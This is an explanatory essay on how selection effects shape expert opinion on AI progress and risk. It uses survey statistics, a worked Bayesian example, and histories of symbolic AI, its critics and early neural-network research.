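# Selection effects on who enters AI research and AI safety

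## How belief about AI shapes who studies it

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when people join a group for reasons related to what an observer wants to learn from them. For example, a pollster who asks mountaineers how dangerous climbing is will hear from people who already found the danger acceptable when they started. Similarly, people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become powerful are more likely to make a career of building it, and people who expect it to become dangerous are more likely to make a career of trying to make it safe. Many who expect neither study something else. The average opinion of experts in the field therefore reflects both what they have learned and what they believed before they joined.

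AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts of AI, makes the basic argument in a short analysis, *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. A person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on things that have little to do with it, such as general optimism or a reading of the history of technology. If optimists are more likely than other people to enter AI, AI experts will be more optimistic than a hypothetical random group of people who had studied the subject just as hard. That group is the right comparison because its members would have the experts' knowledge without the experts' reasons for seeking it.

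Even a rational person can end up too hopeful about the field she chooses. Suppose a graduate estimates how likely AI, fusion and genomics each are to succeed, then enters the field with the highest estimate. Each estimate contains some error, and the highest is more likely to be too high than too low, so she will tend to be too hopeful about whichever field she picks. Van den Steen (2004) derived this result in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* for rational people who start from different beliefs.

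### Terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and the choice matters. In October 2026 the outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of them said AGI already exists and 3.9% said nobody can ever build it. The sample is small, but some of that spread surely comes from people reading the same definition differently.

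*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is a stricter term from the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to set aside tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. A person's *timeline* is their forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, and a short timeline means they expect it soon. In the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042. The date they gave for an even chance that machines could take over every occupation was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak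 a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Nobody has a good explanation for the 56-year gap between the answers to these similar questions.

An *extinction risk estimate*, informally called p(doom), is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median in the December 2024 round was 10% and the mean 18.3%, a sign that a minority gave very high numbers. *AI capabilities work* is research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more, and *AI safety work* is research and policy meant to prevent them from causing serious harm. A *superforecaster* is someone with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, who may have no special knowledge of AI.

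Two pieces of arithmetic complete the list. The *odds* of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the number of times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects them:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who gives a claim a 20% probability and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should raise that probability to 33%, because the odds go from 1:4 to 2:4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change anyone's probability.

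### Entering, staying, answering, speaking

Students choose a doctoral topic or a first employer while knowing little about the field from the inside, and their choice depends heavily on what they already believe about AI. Belief also affects who specialises within AI, since researchers who think human-level AI is near are the most likely to work on it. AI Impacts found that AGI specialists' timelines were roughly two decades shorter than those of other AI researchers.

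Belief about AI also affects whether researchers stay in their jobs, and it can push either way. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, in September 2026, warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of its race. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Each departure made the remaining staff a little less worried on average. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has broadly similar fears but stays. He puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly lowers the risk, according to an interview described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Skeptics'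 departures attract less notice, since a researcher who decides that AGI is a mirage and takes a job in logistics has no reason to publish a letter about it. Well-informed doubters who are absent from a group of experts because their doubts took them elsewhere are its *missing skeptics*.

Expert panels and interviews include only people who are invited and agree to take part. Organisers of expert panels usually invite people with a record in the subject, and in AI risk, most people with such a record thought the risk was worth years of work. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgments in successive rounds, 269 of the 272 eligible participants had at least two years of professional work on AI risk. Nine worked at a frontier AI company, 4% of those who named a type of employer. Requiring experience is reasonable, since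 few people would want the views of novices, but it also excludes anyone who looked at the subject for three months and concluded that it was not worth a career. Availability can exclude very pessimistic people too. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer approached staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an old and influential safety organisation with a very pessimistic outlook. None was available, and many of the people who did take part criticised MIRI.

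*Response bias* is the skew that arises when people with some opinions answer a survey more often than people with others. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom encountered it when they polled experts about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2012 and 2013. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom worried that others who found the idea of HLMI confused had also declined to respond. So they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from a list of leading AI authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three answered, they report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), and all three expected HLMI earlier than the average of their group. This is only mildly reassuring, because the 25 who ignored the second request may well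 have agreed with Dreyfus.

The last selection effect, and probably the strongest, is on who speaks publicly about AI. AI Impacts counted the predictions of human-level AI made since 2000 in a collection that MIRI had compiled, and found 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. AGI researchers are a small part of the AI field, so they are heavily over-represented in the public record. According to AI Impacts, optimists can gather in one specialty without biasing an observer who gives every group its due weight, but bias arises when one group makes more of the predictions that the observer reads. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It acknowledges that it found them through its own contacts, that mostly people with something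 to say agreed, and that safety staff are over-represented.

Surveying more researchers can reduce the influence of the loudest voices, but the results still depend on who replies. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* because they thought a few powerful voices dominated the public debate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an author of the rival survey puts their response rate at 4%, against 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts round. Even the 2024 round had a response rate of only about 10%, according to Portfolio.

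### Other reasons why insiders think differently

Selection is one of several causes that can make insiders differ from outsiders. Another is *learning*, in which evidence people meet inside the field changes their beliefs. *How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, compares what an outside researcher knows with what the chief executive of an AI company knows. It estimates that an ordinary technical employee probably has more than half of the chief executive's extra knowledge. If so, part of any disagreement between staff and outsiders comes from things that outsiders have not seen.

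*Socialization* is a change of belief caused by colleagues, status and group norms rather than new evidence. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds that technical staff at Anthropic talk about danger with more understanding than staff at other companies, and he credits the company's efforts to cultivate that attitude. He may be right. But Anthropic also attracts applicants who already care about safety, and a visitor who talks to the staff cannot tell which attitudes they brought with them and which they developed there. Money can also change people's opinions, or at least the opinions they profess. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* lists the incentive to hype as a reason to discount company leaders' forecasts, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary.

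### A thousand students

An invented example shows how large an effect selection alone can have. In it, 1,000 students each estimate the probability of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, within their lifetimes. The 200 believers answer 60% and the 800 doubters answer 10%, so the average is (200 × 60% + 800 × 10%) ÷ 1,000, or 20%.

Suppose 10% of the 200 believers and 1% of the 800 doubters go into AI. The new field then has 20 believers and 8 doubters, and their average belief is 46% before any of them has read a paper on AI. The 972 students who went elsewhere average 19%, only slightly below the average for all 1,000 students.

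All 28 then see the same evidence, which has a likelihood ratio of 2. A believer's odds rise from 3:2 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. A doubter's odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. The last row of the table adds a case that never happens in practice, in which all 1,000 students see the evidence.

| Group | People | Average before the evidence | Average after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
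| Believers in the field | 20 | 60% | 75% |
| Doubters in the field | 8 | 10% | 18% |
| The whole field | 28 | 46% | 59% |
| All students | 1,000 | 20% | 29.5% |

The students began at 20% and the field ends at 59%, a gap of 39 points. If the changes are counted in the order they happened, selection accounts for 26 points (from 20% to 46%) and learning for 13 (from 46% to 59%). If the field is instead compared with equally informed students, learning accounts for the rise from 20% to 29.5% and selection for the remaining gap of about 29 points, because both groups have seen the same evidence and differ only in membership. The two splits differ by a few points because the same evidence moves a person at 60% by 15 points but a person at 10% by only 8, so a field full of believers seems to learn more from it. Either way, selection accounts for between two thirds and three quarters of the gap.

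An outsider who sees only the field's final figure can badly misjudge the evidence. Someone at 20% who adopts the field's 59% is updating as if the field had found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5.7. The actual ratio was 2, which justifies moving only to 33%. In this example we know that 792 doubters never entered the field, and that they would have ended up at 18% if they had studied the evidence.

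In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a moderated conversation and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the extinction risk estimates that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Beforehand, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% band and their mean was 50.5%, while AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. After the event, the audience's median had risen one band, to between 60% and 80%, and the mean had risen to 56.9%.

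The evening raised the mean by about 6 points, while the audience had arrived 34 points above the researchers. Selection cannot explain all of that 34-point gap, because Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies go on largely unimpeded, a condition missing from the researchers' question, and more than two years of rapid progress separate the surveys. The 6-point rise may not be due only to learning either. Kestin and Soares, one of whom was the speaker, acknowledge that people who have just heard an hour of argument may feel pressure to report a higher number, even anonymously.

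### Temperament or early evidence

The example doesn't explain why the 200 believers said 60%. Perhaps it was temperament, since some people expect large changes from every new technology, and some grew up on science fiction. In that case their high figure carries no information about AI, the informed average is 29.5%, and the field's 59% is about 29 points too high.

But perhaps all 1,000 students would have started at 10%, and 200 of them came across something persuasive early on, such as a striking result or a lecture by someone who understood where the work was heading. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13.5 raises a person's estimate from 10% to 60%. If that evidence was sound, the 800 doubters just haven't seen it yet. Once they saw it, along with the later evidence that people in the field saw, all 1,000 students would reach 75%. The field's 59% would then be 16 points too low, because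 its 8 doubters lower the average.

Both explanations produce the same numbers in the table, except in the row for students who never saw the evidence. A pollster who recorded what each student believed on entering the field, who joined, and what the members thought afterwards still couldn't tell which explanation was right. AI Impacts acknowledges the same problem with its own data, since AGI specialists may be more optimistic because optimists chose the specialty or because the specialists know more.

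Real fields surely contain both kinds of believer, and hints about the proportions conflict. At the Harvard talk, people who had read a great deal about AI risk arrived with estimates similar to those of people who had read little. Something other than the amount of reading seems to have shaped their estimates, though attendees rated their own familiarity and may have done so inaccurately. The record of company leaders points the other way. They are among the groups most obviously self-selected for enthusiasm, yet 80,000 Hours credits them with being among the most accurate about recent progress. Published AI researchers, by contrast, predicted in 2022 that AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. A few years of accurate predictions do not prove that the optimists had seen better evidence, since someone who always expects fast progress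 will be right whenever progress is fast.

### Why two fields can go on disagreeing

Suppose a second field draws on the same 1,000 students but reverses the first field's preferences, attracting 1% of the believers and 10% of the doubters. It has 2 believers and 80 doubters, and its average is 11%. If both fields see the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2, the second field's average rises to 20% and the first's to 59%. A second piece of equally strong evidence raises them to 32% and 70%. Both fields have now seen all the available evidence, but the gap between them is 38 points, slightly wider than the initial gap of about 34.

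This follows from Bayes' rule. A believer's odds start out 13.5 times as high as a doubter's, and shared evidence multiplies both by the same number, so the ratio stays at 13.5. Enough evidence can still bring their probabilities close together. With a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000, the believers reach 99.9% and the doubters 99.1%. But there may not be evidence that strong about AGI or human extinction until the event itself happens. Until then, the two fields can keep disagreeing, as new members with the same starting beliefs replace those who retire.

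In practice, people may interpret the same evidence differently. The Harvard talk raised the estimates of 9 of the 15 attendees who had known only a little about the subject and lowered none, whereas among the 10 self-described experts it raised none and lowered two. Two people prove little, but the pattern is consistent with listeners from different backgrounds assigning different likelihood ratios to the same argument. If they do, further discussion can increase disagreement between two fields. Setbacks may not bring the fields together either. In Van den Steen's model, people who chose a course because they overrated it tend to credit their successes to the choice and blame their failures on outside circumstances. For example, a researcher who promised a breakthrough in ten years and missed it can blame a funding cut and stand by the forecast.

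## Symbolic AI's confident insiders and their critics, 1956–1993

The founders of AI made public forecasts with dates attached, and were still in the field when those forecasts failed. Most of them practised *symbolic AI*, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to explicit rules. The programmer writes down facts and rules about a subject such as chess or grammar, and the computer searches for a combination that solves the problem. A minority worked on neural networks, which learn from examples instead.

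### What the founders promised

Artificial intelligence took its name from a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. The proposal for the meeting, which Dr. Dobb's quotes, was based on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. People who found this absurd had little reason to attend, so believing that machines could think was almost a requirement for joining the field.

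Two of the most confident members were Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US military, and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Newell decided in the autumn of 1955 that computer simulation was the way to understand the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024). He and Simon worked with J. C. Shaw to write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. It and its successor, the General Problem Solver, worked well enough to confirm an old belief that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence, according to This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell*. To people who held that belief, a program that could prove theorems seemed to have already solved the hard part of building an intelligent machine.

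On 14 November 1957 Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and he made four predictions for the next ten years. He and Newell had prepared the talk together, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints much of it.

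| Forecast, due by November 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No agreed date. A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, but a person had posed it decades before |
| A computer will write music that critics value | No agreed date. In 1997 an audience mistook a piece by David Cope's program for Bach |
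| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | Not met |

Simon did warn his audience that successful examples were "still very few". He had a program that could tell the letter O from the letter A, the theorem prover, a decent checkers player, a machine that designed small electric motors and another that composed counterpoint. He extrapolated from these to everything the human mind had ever tackled. In 1958, while their own chess program still had bugs, Newell, Shaw and Simon added that "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be enough to supply the problem-solving power they needed. The chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, in 35 moves. People who knew chess better than they knew computers were harder to impress. One of them recalls, in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, reading about the program and laughing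 at the forecast.

Another forecast of Simon's, from 1960, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, has a worse reputation than it deserves. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, in driving earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services. It isn't clear that he was predicting anything like HLMI.

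Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth founders, was more explicit. In 1961 he thought machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". His most quoted forecast is from 1970, when *Life* magazine reported that he expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to doubt the magazine. Its reporter misspelled the name of the robot in the story, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and greatly exaggerated the abilities of the robot, which could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent time with the reporter told the historian Pamela McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary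 or out of context. The 1967 forecast is a fairer one to judge Minsky by because it appears in his own book, and the generation it allowed ended in the 1990s at the latest.

Some forecasters revised their predictions as they learned more. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to improve its own design would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his guess 16 years later, to 1994, give or take ten years.

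### Dreyfus and his reception

The best-known early critic, Hubert Dreyfus, came from outside the field. He taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). RAND, where his brother worked on computers, hired him to evaluate the research that Newell and Simon led there. The resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries expecting to make gold.

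Dreyfus first reviewed the record in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and in most of it he found early success on simple tasks followed by a stall. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but the prediction failed. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, mainly gaining a better understanding of how hard translation is.

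Dreyfus explained this by describing human abilities that he argued explicit rules could not reproduce. To find a weak piece, a chess player "zeroes in" on part of the board, guided by things at the edge of attention, rather than checking every piece, and only then counts out moves. People also tell the essential from the incidental, and they tolerate ambiguity until the situation forces them to resolve it. His example was a bet on a horse. The horse's age and past form and the choice of jockey usually settle the matter, but it may also count that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them it would sometimes lose to a sensible gambler.

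From this he drew up a table of what computers could and could not do. He judged that they could handle rote association and simple formal tasks, such as checkers and elementary logic, but would manage chess, go and the harder parts of mathematics only to a small extent. His entry under "kinds of program" was "None" for riddles, natural language and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns.

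According to Muehlhauser, AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus's paper, and often misrepresented it when they did respond. The fullest reply is a memo by Seymour Papert of MIT, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). Its tone is contemptuous (Papert writes that his "maiden Aunt Agatha" reaches the same conclusions more honestly), but several of its criticisms are correct. Dreyfus had accused Simon of using an optimistic 1962 article to hide the failures of the chess program. Papert showed that the article was about rules for human players, and that four months later Simon and his colleagues had published a frank account of how mediocre chess programs were, which Dreyfus cited elsewhere in his paper. A chess program had beaten Dreyfus while the paper was in press.

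Papert's most important objection was that Dreyfus had inferred the limits of all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade" without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. Chess proved Papert right, because Deep Blue won largely by examining possible moves, some 200 million positions a second, the method Dreyfus expected to be overwhelmed by the growing number of possibilities.

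Dreyfus has the better record on symbolic AI. Nobody ever wrote down enough rules to make a machine understand ordinary language or recognise faces reliably. Muehlhauser expected little of the 1965 paper because Dreyfus was a specialist in Heidegger, but he judged its criticisms of the AI of the time largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, though he admits to reading it with fifty years of hindsight. Dreyfus was wrong to extend his claim from symbolic programming to digital computers in general. Muehlhauser charitably reads his "digital computer" as shorthand for a computer programmed with the techniques of the day. But Dreyfus also wrote that machines that might one day do what only humans then could "could not be digital computers". Neural networks running on digital computers have since done much of it. In lecture slides called *Alchemy and AI* (2024), Michael Wollowski revisits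 the four areas of stagnation and finds neural networks outperforming people in game playing, translation and pattern recognition.

Dreyfus also had a prior. A philosopher immersed in Heidegger was about as likely to find thinking machines implausible as a man who had just written the Logic Theorist was to find them imminent, and RAND did not choose its evaluator at random from well-informed people.

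### Doubters closer to the work

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took part in the Dartmouth meeting but expected AI to take longer than his colleagues did. At a panel discussion in 1961, he agreed that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain. But he said that nobody could describe a brain in enough detail to do this, and that problems like pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which individual components do not carry out simple, easily described functions. Two years later he said that machines taking over was "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross" that bridge.

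John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, spoke at the same event. McCarthy, another Dartmouth founder, told him his general picture was almost completely false, and Minsky offered bets on what the IBM 704 would eventually do. "How long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked. "Will I live so long?" Neither man persuaded him. In 1966 a committee he chaired reported that it saw no prospect of useful machine translation, and the US government stopped paying for research on it.

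James Lighthill, an applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, was an outsider to AI when Britain's Science Research Council asked him to survey the field. In his 1973 report, he saw value in automation and in computer models of the brain, but little in trying to join the two by building general-purpose robots. He blamed the *combinatorial explosion*, the way the number of possibilities to search multiplies with every step. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

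Insiders knew about the combinatorial explosion. Donald Michie, of Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, had a great deal to lose from Lighthill's report, and he called the explosion the "natural enemy" of the AI researcher in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He believed that stored knowledge would tame it and that complete working models of an intelligent system, "at the most primitive level", were not very far off. The two men agreed about the obstacle, but neither their agreement nor their quarrel shows who was better placed to judge, since Michie knew the programs in detail and Lighthill had no career invested in them.

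Joseph Weizenbaum was an AI researcher who became a critic of the field. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA at MIT, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements into questions. It understood nothing, and he was alarmed to see people confide in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that people should not hand some decisions, such as a judge's or a therapist's, to computers, however capable computers become. McCarthy titled his review of it "An Unreasonable Book". Weizenbaum's case is one of learning, since what he saw in his own laboratory changed his mind, but the lesson was about people and had little bearing on when machines would match them.

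### What the wider field thought

In a 1972 poll, published by Michie, 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to" machine intelligence were asked when they expected a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. They were also asked how long it would take for the research to produce significant industrial benefits, and for AI and the study of the brain to contribute to each other. When asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming".

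Muehlhauser reports that 27% of respondents to Michie's survey expected human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. By these figures Simon and Minsky belonged to the most optimistic quarter or so of their field. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* compares the survey's 63 respondents, whose median estimate was fifty years, with only eleven other known predictions from before 1980, so if the two sets disagree, the famous forecasts are the outliers.

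This comparison has weaknesses. As AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes, little is known about the poll's method, not even whether Michie ran it himself, and nothing shows who declined to take part. The poll also dates from 1972, after several years of disappointment in the field, when some founders had become more cautious too. A letter to Michie in McCarthy's files at Stanford University (1972), dated that April, says that programs more intelligent than humans in every way are probably possible, but that nobody knows how long they will take because fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy had founded his laboratory in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Some of the difference between the founders' early views and the poll results is therefore due to changes in opinion between 1960 and 1972.

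The ordinary members of the field were probably too hopeful as well. Few people would claim that a machine with adult human intelligence existed in 2022, fifty years after 1972. Nobody polled chemists or historians in 1972, so we can't tell whether computer scientists were more hopeful than everyone else.

### Two later groups of believers

Forecasts of human-level AI, or something like it, became rare after this. MIRI's collection of predictions has only three such forecasts made between 1971 and 1992. Researchers turned to *expert systems*, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. One that configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. A few projects still had larger ambitions.

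Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 and opened an institute for it in Tokyo in 1982. The ministry planned to spend ten years building computers that would reason from stored knowledge, using logic as their basic operation and many processors at once, and converse in ordinary language. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, asked for researchers under 35. Large electronics companies lent most of them, so the staff were assigned more than self-selected, and belief in the project lay mainly with Fuchi and the planners. The institute built parallel machines and a programming language for them, but cheap general-purpose computers improved faster, and companies saw no market for the specialized ones. The project wound down in the early 1990s without producing computers that could converse as planned.

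American companies responded to the Japanese plan by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, where Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984. Lenat thought expert systems broke down so easily because they lacked common sense, the millions of things that everyone knows and nobody writes down, such as that dead people stay dead. He planned to have people write them down, and expected that after about a decade Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading. His staff went on entering facts and rules by hand for decades, and the project became a company in the mid-1990s with some commercial customers. Cyc never reached the point where it could learn the rest by reading. Lenat led it until his death in 2023.

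Cyc is an example of selection through who stays. Anyone on the project who concluded that common sense could not be typed in had strong reason to leave, so the idea's reputation among those who remained is weak evidence of its merits. Newell also stayed with his question, though he kept changing his methods. The National Academy of Sciences describes him spending the rest of his career on the limitations of his early programs. What he learned changed how he built models of the mind, but he kept pursuing a general one.

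### How much selection explains

Selection explains which views of AI progress were published better than it explains why the forecasts were wrong. Most early AI publications contain no forecast, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to write about it than Simon or Minsky did. Shannon's doubts are known partly because someone transcribed a panel discussion and Dreyfus quoted it.

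The case for a selection effect is weaker for the insiders. The founders came to Dartmouth because they believed thinking machines were possible. Shannon shared that belief but expected a long wait, and Good and McCarthy kept it even as they pushed back or gave up their predicted dates. The self-selected believers have been much closer to right than Dreyfus about whether computers could do the tasks in dispute at all. Their biggest mistake was about speed, and a person can join a field for its goal without a firm view on how soon it will be reached.

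Ordinary overoptimism about one's own work fits the specific errors better. Simon forecast chess and theorem proving while he was writing programs for both, and Gelernter's three-year promise was for the kind of program he had just built. Van den Steen's result that people tend to overrate whatever they choose to work on predicts this pattern without assuming any special enthusiasm for AI. Sceptics could be overoptimistic too. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who collected other people's failed forecasts about machine translation, chose to report an estimate that a reliable machine for reading print was about five years away. Dreyfus noted that the five years had passed without one.

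Money mattered more in later years. Patrick Winston, who led MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". This is strong testimony because he had nothing to gain by admitting it. However, Simon made his forecasts in an after-dinner speech to operations researchers, and Minsky made his bets during an argument with a man from Bell Labs.

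Fear of losing funding could also make researchers say less. In June 1972 Michie and nine others met at Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence and concluded that it was too early to speculate about the effects of their work. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that this conclusion was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding. In 1984, while investors were investing heavily in expert systems, senior AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a panel where they warned one another that expectations had risen too high.

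Muehlhauser tried to estimate what he would have concluded at the time. With fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have accepted their optimism. With more than 40 hours and the job of advising a funder, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

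## The neural-network minority and the companies founded to build AGI

Neural-network research had overconfident insiders too. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the *perceptron*, a machine that learned to tell patterns apart by correcting its own mistakes. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected later versions of the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of their existence. For much of the next half century most AI researchers thought the approach was a dead end, but the few who kept working on it were right about the method.

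### What *Perceptrons* proved

A unit in a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. After each wrong answer, training adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the right answer. Rosenblatt showed that this procedure always finds weights that give the right answers, if such weights exist.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert identified tasks for which no such weights exist. The simplest is "exclusive or", in which a unit with two inputs must fire when exactly one input is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so *t* is at least 0. It must fire for either input alone, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are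 on. Minsky and Papert proved related results for larger tasks, such as deciding whether a drawn figure is in one piece.

A middle layer of units solves this problem. One middle unit fires when at least one input is on, another fires when both are, and the output unit fires when the first does and the second doesn't. But Rosenblatt's rule could only correct a unit whose right answer was known, and nobody knew the right answers for the middle units. Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold, but they were wrong to judge, by intuition, that studying extra layers would be "sterile".

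### How a guess became the consensus

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how the field came to treat Minsky and Papert's guess that neural networks could go no further as part of their proof. In this "official" interpretation, AI had to abandon neural networks. Olazaran attributes the interpretation to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and hierarchy. Researchers closer to the subject had read the same proofs in several ways, and the field rewrote its history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

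*A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) calls the training of multilayer networks the "reverse salient" of neural-network research, the lagging part that holds back the rest. It follows three of the early groups, which ended separately. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford moved to adaptive signal filtering. The group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to symbolic AI and built Shakey, the robot in the *Life* article that misquoted Minsky. Rosenblatt continued working on neural networks but died in a boating accident in 1971.

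These exits made the consensus look better founded than it was. Once the neural-network researchers had left AI, a funder who asked AI experts about neural networks was mostly asking people who had chosen the rival method. The experts' low opinion of networks partly resulted from selection on prior belief. Papert (1988) acknowledged that he was not an impartial witness, and wrote that the standard history gave him a role in a "romantic story" about two sister sciences, one drawn from the study of the brain and the other artificial.

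The critics also had a practical case. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an online essay, argues that large networks would have needed unaffordable amounts of silicon, because early computers saved money by reusing one small processor for everything. If so, it was reasonable in 1970 to give up on networks for the next ten years, but a mistake to treat that decision as permanent.

### The people who stayed

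Geoffrey Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, under a supervisor who had lost faith in neural networks and urged him to switch. Hinton thought that the brain had to learn somehow, and obviously not by following written rules. Yann LeCun learned about the perceptron as a student in Paris, from a book in which Papert described it favourably. Jürgen Schmidhuber has said that from his teens he wanted to build a machine cleverer than himself. Yoshua Bengio took up neural networks as a graduate student in Montreal, after reading Hinton's papers. All four chose them before there was strong evidence that the method would work on hard problems.

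In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, which solved the problem of how to train a network's middle layer. It uses units whose output changes smoothly, so a small change in any weight causes a small change in the final error. The method then uses calculus to work backwards from the output layer and calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. LeCun used it at Bell Labs to read handwritten digits, and banks adopted it to read cheques.

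Neural networks fell out of favor again in the 1990s. Rival methods, especially the support vector machine, had better mathematical guarantees and worked well on the small datasets of the time. In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, one of the support vector machine's inventors, bet a colleague a dinner that within ten years nobody in their right mind would use neural networks like those of the day. LeCun, who witnessed the bet, was still using them in 2005.

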